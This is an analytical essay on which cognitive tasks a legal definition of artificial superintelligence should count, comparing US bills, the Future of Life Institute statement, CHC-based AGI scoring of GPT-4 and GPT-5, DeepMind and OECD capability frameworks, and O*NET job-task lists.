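# Which cognitive tasks should a legal definition of superintelligence count?

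## What current definitions leave open: which tasks count

Artificial superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at intellectual work in general, unlike a chess program, which outperforms them at one game. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. For a decade the idea was used mostly in philosophy and forecasting, where nobody had to decide whether a particular system qualified. Since the autumn of 2025, campaigners have called for a ban on such systems, and members of the US Congress have written definitions of them into bills, one of which carries prison terms. If such a bill became law, an agency or a court would have to decide whether a particular system met the definition.

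Nearly all the proposed definitions compare an AI system with human beings on a set of tasks, called the task set here. The system qualifies if it does well enough on enough of those tasks. The phrase "cognitive tasks" suggests what belongs in the task set, but leaves open whether driving a lorry or composing a lullaby counts, and whether drafting a contract is one task or many.

### The petition and the bills

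The best-known wording comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In a paragraph headed "Context", the institute writes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building, in the coming decade, superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under a separate heading below, the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project.

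The petition's demand does not define superintelligence. The petition's phrase about cognitive tasks describes the companies' goal, and the signatories did not, strictly speaking, adopt it as the boundary of a ban. This hardly matters for a petition whose declared aim is to make opposition visible. But a legislator who copied the phrase into a statute would be using a description of a business goal as a legal rule.

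A month before the Statement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill with a proper statutory definition, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938. Under it, artificial superintelligence is AI that exhibits, or that someone could easily modify to exhibit, three characteristics together:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
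2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"; the bill mentions decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior by name.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The second condition, which compares the system with humans, is unclear in two ways. The senators joined "most domains" and "most tasks" with "or" without saying which count governs. The two can give different answers because some domains contain far more tasks than others. A system could beat humans in six small domains out of ten and still do worse than them on most tasks. It is also unclear whether the three named areas are only examples or whether a system must match humans in all three, regardless of how it performs elsewhere.

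Which tasks count matters little in S. 2938, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. It requires developers who train a system with more than 10^26 computing operations to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy. They may not deploy the system unless they do, and the penalty for a violation is at least $1,000,000 a day. The definition of superintelligence affects only the program's study of how likely controlled AI systems are to reach that level and what the government might do if they seem about to, including nationalization. Officials can write a useful report using a vague definition, but a judge would find it harder to sentence someone under one.

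The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, would put judges in that position. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system meets the definition if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also meets the definition if it is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by bringing down or weakening the US government.

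Less careful versions that don't mention tasks circulated on the same day. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human".

The two sponsors had changed their wording by 23 September, when they introduced the bill. Their press release, reprinted in the *Orlando Advocate* as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that can destroy or disempower humanity. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also uses "most domains". The Associated Press report in the *Los Angeles Times*, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*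 (2026), shortens the test to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

In the less than three weeks between the first summary and the release, a change of four or five common words greatly narrowed the sponsors' published description. The release drops "match", so parity with humans no longer suffices, and it replaces "a broad range" with "most". Forty domains out of a hundred are a broad range in ordinary English, but they are not most of the hundred. A system at human parity in forty domains would fit the first wording but not the second. Both wordings are only the sponsors' descriptions, and a court would apply the text of the bill.

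The two bills also join their conditions differently, which affects how much the wording of the task phrase matters. S. 2938 uses "and", so it doesn't cover a system that beats people at most tasks but cannot run on its own for long. A loose task phrase therefore matters only for systems that already meet the other two conditions. The Sanders and Casar bill uses "or", so a system that meets the task test counts as superintelligence even if it threatens nobody, and broadening the task phrase broadens the ban by the same amount.

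According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, and company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is still in committee. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, identifies it as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that its separate, temporary pause on advanced AI would apply at 10^25 training operations. Among the obstacles Landes lists is the need for a definition that can survive constitutional scrutiny.

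Because neither the summary nor the release names the domains, opponents can already argue that the bill covers existing systems. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish report on the bill, cites Caleb Max, who argues that some company executives could say they have already crossed the threshold, which would turn the bill into a ban on AI itself. Max heads an association that promotes business-friendly AI legislation, so he has an interest in this reading, but neither document rules it out. Nor is his scenario far-fetched. Axios noted that on the day of Sanders's announcement OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common term for AI at roughly human level in all areas. It would be hard to exclude a system that is AGI from a definition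 based on the phrases "match or exceed" and "a broad range".

According to TRT Haber, the 19-page bill also lists specific precursor capabilities, including the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly speed it up. An adviser who helped draft the bill said the purpose was to prevent AI systems from improving themselves in a loop. Because the drafters singled out one activity that worried them, they did not need a total set of tasks to count it against.

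### Definitions from researchers

Researchers have been no more specific than legislators about which tasks count, usually because they did not have to decide whether a particular system qualified. The fullest account is in the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* of *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He reserves the term "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, and that can also learn new skills and apply its abilities in new domains. He points out that no single human could pass this test, because it describes what a large group of the best experts could do together. Aguirre sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must far surpass human capabilities across all domains and outperform the collective expertise of humanity.

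On that scale, the Statement's phrase is close to the line between AGI and superintelligence. Its "essentially all cognitive tasks" is the same breadth that Aguirre requires for AGI. The phrase goes beyond AGI only in the words "significantly outperform all humans", which concern how well a system performs on each task.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, writes of AI agents that can generally outperform humans "in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". These two categories overlap only partly. Solving a crossword is cognitive work that hardly anyone pays for, and laying bricks is paid work that many people would not call cognitive. Kolt does not need to settle the boundary, because he is writing about the role such agents would play in the legal system whenever they arrive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement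 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose binding rules. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but inspectors would never have to apply that description, because the draft agreement instead prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restricts certain research.

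| Text | Level on each task | Breadth | What else the text requires or allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | significantly better than all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | nothing; the phrase is background to the demand |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | equal to humans or better | most domains or tasks | *and* long autonomous operation, *and* potential self-modification beyond control |
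| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September 2026 | equal to humans or better | a broad range of domains or tasks | *or* the ability to disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, release of 23 September 2026 (Orlando Advocate) | better than humans | most domains | *or* the ability to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Aguirre (Keep the Future Human) | far better than humans, even collectively | all domains | nothing |
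| Kolt | generally better than humans | cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities | nothing |
| Scher and colleagues | substantially smarter than humans | all cognitive tasks | the binding limits apply to training compute |

The third column contains quantifiers ("most", "all", "a broad range") and very general nouns, but no list of tasks or rule for producing one.

### Four choices for a drafter

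A drafter has to make four decisions before using any definition in the table to judge whether a system is superintelligent. The first is the task set, which could be, for example, the mental abilities that psychologists test, the tasks that people perform in paid jobs, or everything that a computer could in principle do. The second is the task unit, meaning the size at which to divide activity into single tasks. Medicine could be one task, or diagnosis could be, or reading one scan. The third is how to combine the results, which requires a weight for each task and an averaging rule. The fourth is the threshold, which consists of two numbers: how well a system must do on a single task, and on how much of the task set it must do that well.

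A short formula shows how these fit together. Suppose the task set has $n$ tasks. Let $p_i$ be 1 if the system reaches the required level on task $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that task. The coverage share is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, p_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

If all tasks have equal weight, every $w_i$ is $1/n$, and $C$ is the number of tasks on which the system succeeds divided by the number of tasks on the list. The denominator is the total for the whole list, counted in tasks or in weight. The system falls under the definition if $C$ is above some cut-off $\theta$.

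"Most" sets the cut-off at one half. "Essentially all" sets it near 1, but that could mean 0.95 or 0.999, and a system could reach the first years before any system reaches the second. "A broad range" doesn't specify a number. Even when the cut-off is clear, $C$ is undefined until someone lists the $n$ tasks and their weights.

The drafter's choices would not matter for some systems. If a system reaches the required level on every task that anyone might propose, every $p_i$ is 1, and because the weights sum to 1, $C$ is 1 on any list. If it fails every task, $C$ is 0 on any list. The choices matter for systems that score far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others, which people in the field often call "jagged".

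Suppose an imaginary system is tested on ten equally weighted tasks. It beats every human at translation, programming, arithmetic, theorem proving, recalling case law and chess. It does worse than an ordinary adult at running a year-long project, calming an angry customer, judging whether a witness is lying and finding its way around an unfamiliar building. Its coverage share is 6/10, so it counts as superintelligent under a "most tasks" definition but not under an "essentially all" definition. A second drafter then merges arithmetic and theorem proving into "mathematics" and removes chess because it is a game. Both edits are reasonable, but they reduce the share to 4/8, which is no longer most. A ban that uses the "most tasks" definition would therefore stop covering the system, even though the system and its test results are the same. These edits changed only the task set and the task unit.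 Different weights could have the same effect, as could an averaging rule that let a very large lead in arithmetic make up for failure elsewhere.

The systems that matter will probably look more like this one than like a system that beats people at every task or at none. Aguirre gives two arguments against speaking of "human level" intelligence. First, people differ so widely in their ability to do any given kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level to reach. Second, intelligence has many dimensions, and although human abilities correlate to some extent, the correlations may be quite different in AI. He concludes that even with an agreed human level for each capability, AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others. In his example, machines were far ahead in rapid arithmetic and memory but fell short in abstract reasoning and creative problem-solving. Such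 examples date quickly because the gaps change from one generation of models to the next, but the argument about correlations does not depend on them. A person who scores high on one mental test is more likely to score high on another, so even a somewhat arbitrary selection of tests gives a rough idea of their overall ability. If that correlation is weaker in AI systems, the choice of tests matters more.

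### What a legal definition has to achieve

A definition can be good for one purpose and bad for another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes definitions meant for building the technology, for studying its effects and for regulating it. A regulatory definition sets how far a law reaches and what an agency may do under it, and does not have to capture the essence of intelligence. The review cites Krafft and colleagues' finding that policymakers favour definitions of AI based on human-like performance, while AI researchers more often favour those based on technical function. All the statutory wordings above follow the policymakers' preference.

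In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, Jonas Schuett, a scholar of AI law and policy, sets out requirements for definitions used in regulation. A definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow for the goal of the law. It should be precise, the people bound by it should be able to understand and use it, and it should last as the technology changes. Each requirement poses a different problem for a definition based on tasks.

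How broad the task test should be depends on the law's purpose. The sponsors of the Ban Act want to prevent machines that humans cannot control. For that purpose, a test is too broad if it covers a system that merely excels at most kinds of office work, and too narrow if it excludes one that could seize power but is bad at writing poetry. Sanders and Casar address the risk of being too narrow with the "or" in their definition. In the literature review's terms, this is an extending definition, which adds to a word something its ordinary meaning might not include. S. 2938 instead narrows the term by requiring three conditions together, which makes the definition less likely to be too broad but more likely to be too narrow.

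Under a precise definition, two competent assessors with the same test results should reach the same verdict. "Most tasks" fails this test for the imaginary system above, since each assessor may use a different list of tasks. Courts might not necessarily settle the list as experts expect, because, according to the review, courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their widely shared ordinary meaning. A judge might well exclude driving from "cognitive tasks" where a psychologist would include it.

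Usability is the hardest requirement to meet here. The Ban Act would forbid people to *develop* superintelligence, so developers need to know where the line is before they cross it, but task performance is measured on a system that already exists. The clause about systems that are easy to modify makes this harder still, because it extends the test to abilities the system has not yet shown. A penalty for recklessness presupposes that the accused could have recognised the risk, and without a specified set of tasks it is difficult to say what evidence should have led them to recognise it.

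A legal definition that uses a proxy for its goal can stop serving that goal as technology changes. The review gives the example of US export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, which initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The threshold was precise, but the government had to revise it six times within a decade as chips improved, and the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries. A closed list of tasks could also become outdated as new kinds of work appear and old ones become less important. "Essentially all cognitive tasks" would never need such a revision, but only because it is too vague for a developer to check a system against.

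## The psychometric view: count human cognitive abilities

Psychologists who work in psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits with standard tests, have compiled a list of human mental abilities from a century of results. On the psychometric view, a drafter should use that list to define "cognitive tasks" instead of writing a new one. The list would include the quick reactions and visual scanning that a lorry driver needs, but not lorry driving itself.

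The best argument for this view is that the list is older than the dispute. Neither AI companies nor people who wanted to ban AI wrote it, so neither side could have picked the entries to make a particular system pass or fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates the psychometric one highly on breadth for a similar reason. Psychologists fixed the structure in advance, and nobody can narrow it after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision, so a company could not claim success by pointing to the half of the list where its system does well. The list is also short, and psychologists have already given people tests for many of its entries. These tests were designed to measure "human cognitive performance", which is the comparison the bills call for.

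### How test scores become abilities

The list comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations between many test scores by a smaller number of underlying abilities, called factors. Suppose a few thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. In this invented example the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, and so do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. The analyst models a person's standardised score on test $j$ as

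$$z_j = \lambda_j f + e_j,$$

where $f$ is the person's level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_j$ is whatever is peculiar to the test, including luck. Two tests that depend on the same factor then correlate at $\lambda_j \lambda_k$.

If a single factor lay behind all four tests, the product of the two correlations within the pairs would equal the product of two correlations across them. But 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49 and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, so one factor is not enough. Two factors fit, one verbal and one spatial. Each test has a loading of about 0.84 on its factor, because 0.84 squared is about 0.7. To produce the cross-correlations of 0.3, the two factors must correlate at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which means that people who are good with words tend to be somewhat better than average with shapes. With many tests and many factors, the analyst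 can run the same procedure on the correlations between the factors to get a smaller set of broader abilities.

The American psychologist John Carroll did this for his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, reanalysing more than 460 existing sets of test scores and arranging the resulting abilities in three levels. Kevin McGrew later merged Carroll's scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from acquired knowledge. The merged scheme is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises McGrew's version, whose bottom level has over 80 narrow abilities. The middle level has 16 broad ones, including fluid reasoning, visual processing, short-term memory and quantitative knowledge, but also smell, touch and bodily movement. The top level is a general factor,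 $g$, which captures the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others.

CHC has critics within psychology, and psychologists still revise it. For example, McGrew's table lists a single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while AI researchers have worked from a later version that splits it in two.

### A hundred points for an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply CHC to machines. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, is at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and McGrew is a co-author. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains from CHC's broad abilities, leaving out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100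 means AGI.

Most of the points come from small tests worth one or two points each. To earn the two points for commonsense, a system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about everyday morality, with no partial credit. In science, it gets one point for earning the top grade in a US Advanced Placement exam, which school pupils take, in physics, chemistry or biology, and a second point for doing the same in another of these subjects. The third subject adds no points, because the test is meant to show appreciable knowledge of science, not of every subject.

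The test of induction uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. Evaluators present them once in pictures and once in words. For each format, a system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one if it scores between the median and the 90th percentile, and two if it scores higher. In one test of long-term memory, the evaluator gives the system a 3,000-word story, waits until it has gone through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks about the plot in a new session. The speed domain has ten one-point tests, including quick arithmetic and using a virtual mouse.

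The standard for a "well-educated adult" varies from test to test. On speed, a system only has to match the average performance of such adults. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, and the top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of those who take the exam. The paper acknowledges that 100 points describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a college degree. Few real adults would probably reach that score.

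They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | half of induction; adapting to a changed rule |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | all of sound, most of vision, half of linking the senses |
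| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everywhere |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | all four points for not inventing facts; two for fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning and scanning; part of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | word sounds, rhythm, music, part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

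The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. That figure also appears in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which rescores the domains with a different averaging rule. A third of the 30-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not process images or sound.

On these scores, whether GPT-5 meets a "most domains or tasks" test like the one in S. 2938 depends on whether a court counts domains or tasks. If every point is an equal share of the task set, GPT-5's coverage share is 0.57, so by August 2025 a commercial model already matched educated adults on most tasks. But GPT-5 got full marks in only two of the ten domains and more than half the points in only five, which is still not most. A court using CHC would know which abilities to test, but it would still have to choose between "domains" and "tasks". The bill's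 other two conditions might exclude GPT-5 anyway.

The revision of CHC that split long-term memory into two abilities also affects the total. If the two memory domains were merged again and the resulting nine domains had equal weight, GPT-5 would score 61%.

Both models are now old. In August 2026, the project page for Hendrycks and colleagues' paper still listed only these two, and nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a note on Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, that there is a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The Center for AI Safety newsletter described this as a forecast of AGI itself, although Hendrycks and colleagues put AGI at 100. A system that scored 95 could still lack half the points for long-term memory storage.

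The definition also did not settle the argument over whether OpenAI's Astra model is AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester complains that he then argued from ten other requirements, which he had set out in a bet.

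Even if someone did score Astra, a court might not be able to rely on the result. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the tests so that anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time. They expect different people to produce different scores and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable. Grading this way makes the definition harder to game than a fixed set of questions, which a company could train on. But in a criminal trial, each side could bring its own grader, and the two could reach different scores.

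### Two other lists of abilities

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a different list for the same purpose. It draws on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind, as well as psychological theory. It names eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

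Under their procedure, evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally ones that have never been public. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues consider it a significant weakness if a system falls below the human median on even one faculty.

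So far the framework is only a plan for a test. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing evaluations of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework, they also launched a hackathon to get outsiders to build the missing tests.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, spent five years on its AI Capability Indicators. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* covers nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 describes things that AI mastered long ago, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The experts placed the AI of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

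Those ratings are nearly two years old, and each is for the best AI of any kind in that area, so together they don't describe any one system. On creativity, for instance, the experts put AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, at level 3 and typical language models at level 2. A legal definition has to apply to a particular system, so a regulator could use the scales but not the published ratings.

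| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the list | factor analysis of human test scores | psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | experts' view of the stages of AI development |
| Bodily movement | left out, apart from a virtual mouse | part of one faculty | two of nine scales |
| Social ability | spread over several domains | a faculty of its own | a scale of its own |
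| Speed | a tenth of the total | measured separately, not a faculty | no scale of its own |
| Human standard | well-educated adult | adults with upper secondary education, by percentile | full human equivalence |
| Result | one score out of 100, plus a profile | ten percentiles | nine levels |

The three lists overlap heavily on language, reasoning, memory and vision, but their differences would still matter under a ban. A system with no robot body could score 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. On the OECD's list, it could reach the top level on at most seven of the nine scales, because the other two cover handling objects and robotics. Seven of nine is 78%, which is "most" but hardly "essentially all". The OECD included physical abilities because it wanted to compare AI with the full range of human abilities used in the job market, but the word "cognitive" in the bills is a reason to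 leave them out.

Researchers who start from CHC still end up with different lists. McGrew has 16 broad abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues have ten domains, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five. Hendrycks and colleagues also award a system up to three points for generating images and short videos, a task most human test batteries do not include. They concede that people do this partly in their heads and partly with tools, and include it as an approximate measure of imagination. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes CHC's independent origin from the later choices about adapting tests, setting weights and certifying results. The argument from independence applies only to the origin, and people with a stake in the dispute could make all of the later choices.

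### Whether human abilities carry over to machines

Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ. If everybody gets the same score on a test, that score cannot correlate with anything, so an ability that all healthy adults share equally will not show up as a factor, however important it is. This omission is harmless when psychologists compare people with one another, but more serious when they compare people with a machine, which may lack such an ability.

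The LessWrong essay *A bad definition of AGI* gives a possible example. The writer asked a model to make a change and, once it had done so, asked whether the change was a good idea. The model said no. The writer compares this to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you that you look awful. The essay argues that GPT-5 lacks something that nearly all people have and that the definition fails to capture, though the writer finds it hard to say what. One odd exchange is weak evidence, but if such an ability exists, factor analysis of human scores would be a poor way to find it. The DeepMind list is somewhat less likely to miss such an ability because it also draws on studies of patients, and a brain injury can reveal an ability that everyone else takes for granted.

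There is also a problem with abilities that do vary between people. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same level of ability have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. For a person at level $f$, the expected score on test $j$ is

$$E(x_j \mid f) = \tau_j + \lambda_j f,$$

and invariance requires the starting point $\tau_j$ and the loading $\lambda_j$ to be the same in both groups. An English vocabulary test fails this requirement if one group consists of recent immigrants. They will score lower than native speakers with the same verbal ability, and the gap will reflect how long they have spoken English. To check for invariance, researchers fit the factor model to both groups. They ask whether the same tests depend on the same factors, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the starting points do. If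 any of these checks fails, a difference in average scores may not be a difference in ability.

There are good reasons to doubt that these tests are invariant between people and language models. Repeating a list of words in order tests how much a person can hold in mind, but a language model still has the list in its input text while it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory in text and none for working memory in sound, so their success with text may be weak evidence of working memory in general. GPT-5 also got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, a combination that would indicate a neurological disorder in a person.

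Hendrycks and colleagues report no test of invariance. They could not have run one with only two systems, because any two tests on which the systems' scores differ would correlate perfectly, positively or negatively. They cite two 2024 studies of larger collections of models, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in training.

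This makes it likely that factor analysis would find a general factor in language models too, but it would not show that the factor is the same one found in humans. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all increase with age, so factor analysis would find a strong general factor that simply reflects age. Training compute could produce a general factor in models in the same way. A general factor also would not show whether the broad abilities underneath it divide up as they do in people. And many models are variants of one another, so a sample of several hundred may contain far fewer independent cases.

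In reply, Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They accept that tests of on-the-spot reasoning, which predict how well people do on other cognitive tests, may not do so for AI. They therefore do not treat reasoning as a strong proxy for overall intelligence, and they weight every domain equally because they are agnostic about which abilities matter most in a machine. They use CHC as an inventory of what educated people can do, which can be useful even if a machine's abilities are organised quite differently. Burnell and colleagues similarly ask what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so.

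I expect a court would find this reply reasonable, since the bills' test is whether a system matches or exceeds humans, not whether it thinks like one. But the reply gives up much of what made the tests valuable. Because human abilities are correlated, a psychologist can predict from a few tests how a person will do at other tasks. Without those correlations, full marks in ten domains show only that a system can pass the tests in those domains. Concluding that it matches people across "most tasks" would require separate evidence that the tests also predict how machines perform on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to gather this evidence for the faculties they list.

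Evaluators also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with its tools. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage in tests run in a new session with external tools switched off. Developers work around this weakness by giving a model very long inputs or a database to search. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes these methods as ways of faking persistence. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions" and argue that they become expensive and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit that this can make the result harder to interpret, because a system that looks up a historical date has not shown that it remembers it. For a ban, I think evaluators should test the whole system, because a system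 that takes over a power grid is just as dangerous if it kept its plans in a file.

### A scale that stops at human level

Even a perfect test of these abilities would not identify superintelligence. The score stops at 100 points, which means that a system has matched an educated adult. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, and a system that proved every open conjecture would get the same ten. The OECD's scales similarly stop at level 5, which is full human equivalence. The OECD experts rated symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, at only level 2 for problem solving, even though it is superhuman in narrow areas such as logistics planning.

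How much this matters depends on the wording of the law. A score out of 100 could in principle show that a system matches humans, which is enough under S. 2938. If a law requires a system to exceed humans, an evaluator would need to know how the best people perform, not just average or well-educated people.

DeepMind's percentiles go higher, but they also have an upper limit. In a sample of 1,000 people, a system can at most beat all 1,000, which doesn't show how it compares with the best mathematician or negotiator in the world. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to reach the sample's maximum on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human capability, so a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny.

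A drafter could keep the ten domains and replace the educated adult with the best human experts. This would work for mathematics, where problems can get harder without any obvious limit, but not for every narrow ability. For example, one test asks a system to repeat a phone number after two days. Many people can do that perfectly, so a system could at best match them. If a law required a system to outperform all humans on every item, a few such items would make the definition impossible to meet. The drafter would have to remove them or accept a tie, and in either case would no longer be using the psychologists' list unchanged.

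Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. They do not claim that their own score measures it, or that his "domains of interest" are their ten domains. They also list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can do all of AI research without human help. A system could therefore pose the dangers that worry the bill's drafters and still score well below 100, perhaps because it cannot keep a beat or read a clock. The "or" clause in the Sanders and Casar bill might cover such a system, but a test based only on the ten domains would not.

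The ten domains also leave out most of what people learn on the job. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives novel research and leading a company as examples of especially important cognitive skills, and the tests include neither. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable know-how because they wanted to describe one educated person, not the combined skills of the millions of people in an economy. They say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they leave economic measurements to others. The OECD has tried to connect abilities to jobs by comparing its nine indicators with what occupations require, and O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, has its own list of abilities.

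## The occupational view: count the tasks of recorded jobs

Besides its list of abilities, the O*NET database contains short statements of what people do with those abilities at work, each belonging to one occupation. On the occupational view, a legal definition should count the tasks these statements describe. That would include lorry driving, which the psychologists' list leaves out, though someone would still have to decide which of a driver's tasks are cognitive.

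This view appeals to drafters because a statute could cite a list that already exists. The Department of Labor publishes O*NET under an open licence, numbers each release and archives the old ones. If a law referred to "the tasks in O*NET 31.0", a developer, a prosecutor and a judge would all read the same file. The list also describes the work itself, so an assessor who watched a system do an accountant's tasks would not have to argue that the result predicts something else, as they would with a vocabulary test.

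Regulators have relied on such lists before. According to the Labor Department's supporting statement for O*NET (2024), no statute names the database, but federal employment regulations define it. Other regulations still cite its predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, in 23 places, including rules for deciding who is disabled and administering immigration law. Officials therefore have long experience using job lists to settle a person's legal position, but not to compare a machine with a worker.

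### How the database is built

The *Task Statements* file in O*NET's release 31.0 (August 2026) has 18,838 tasks. According to O*NET's *What's New?* page, 923 occupations have detailed data, so the average occupation has about 20 tasks.

Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so if nurses and surveyors both write reports, the file has a separate statement for each. To group similar tasks, O*NET's analysts link them to broader work activities at three levels. The most specific level has 2,087 detailed activities, according to O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs* groups these under 332 intermediate activities, which belong to general ones such as "Monitoring and Controlling Resources". O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, or nearly 12 tasks per activity on average. A drafter could use any of these levels as the task unit.

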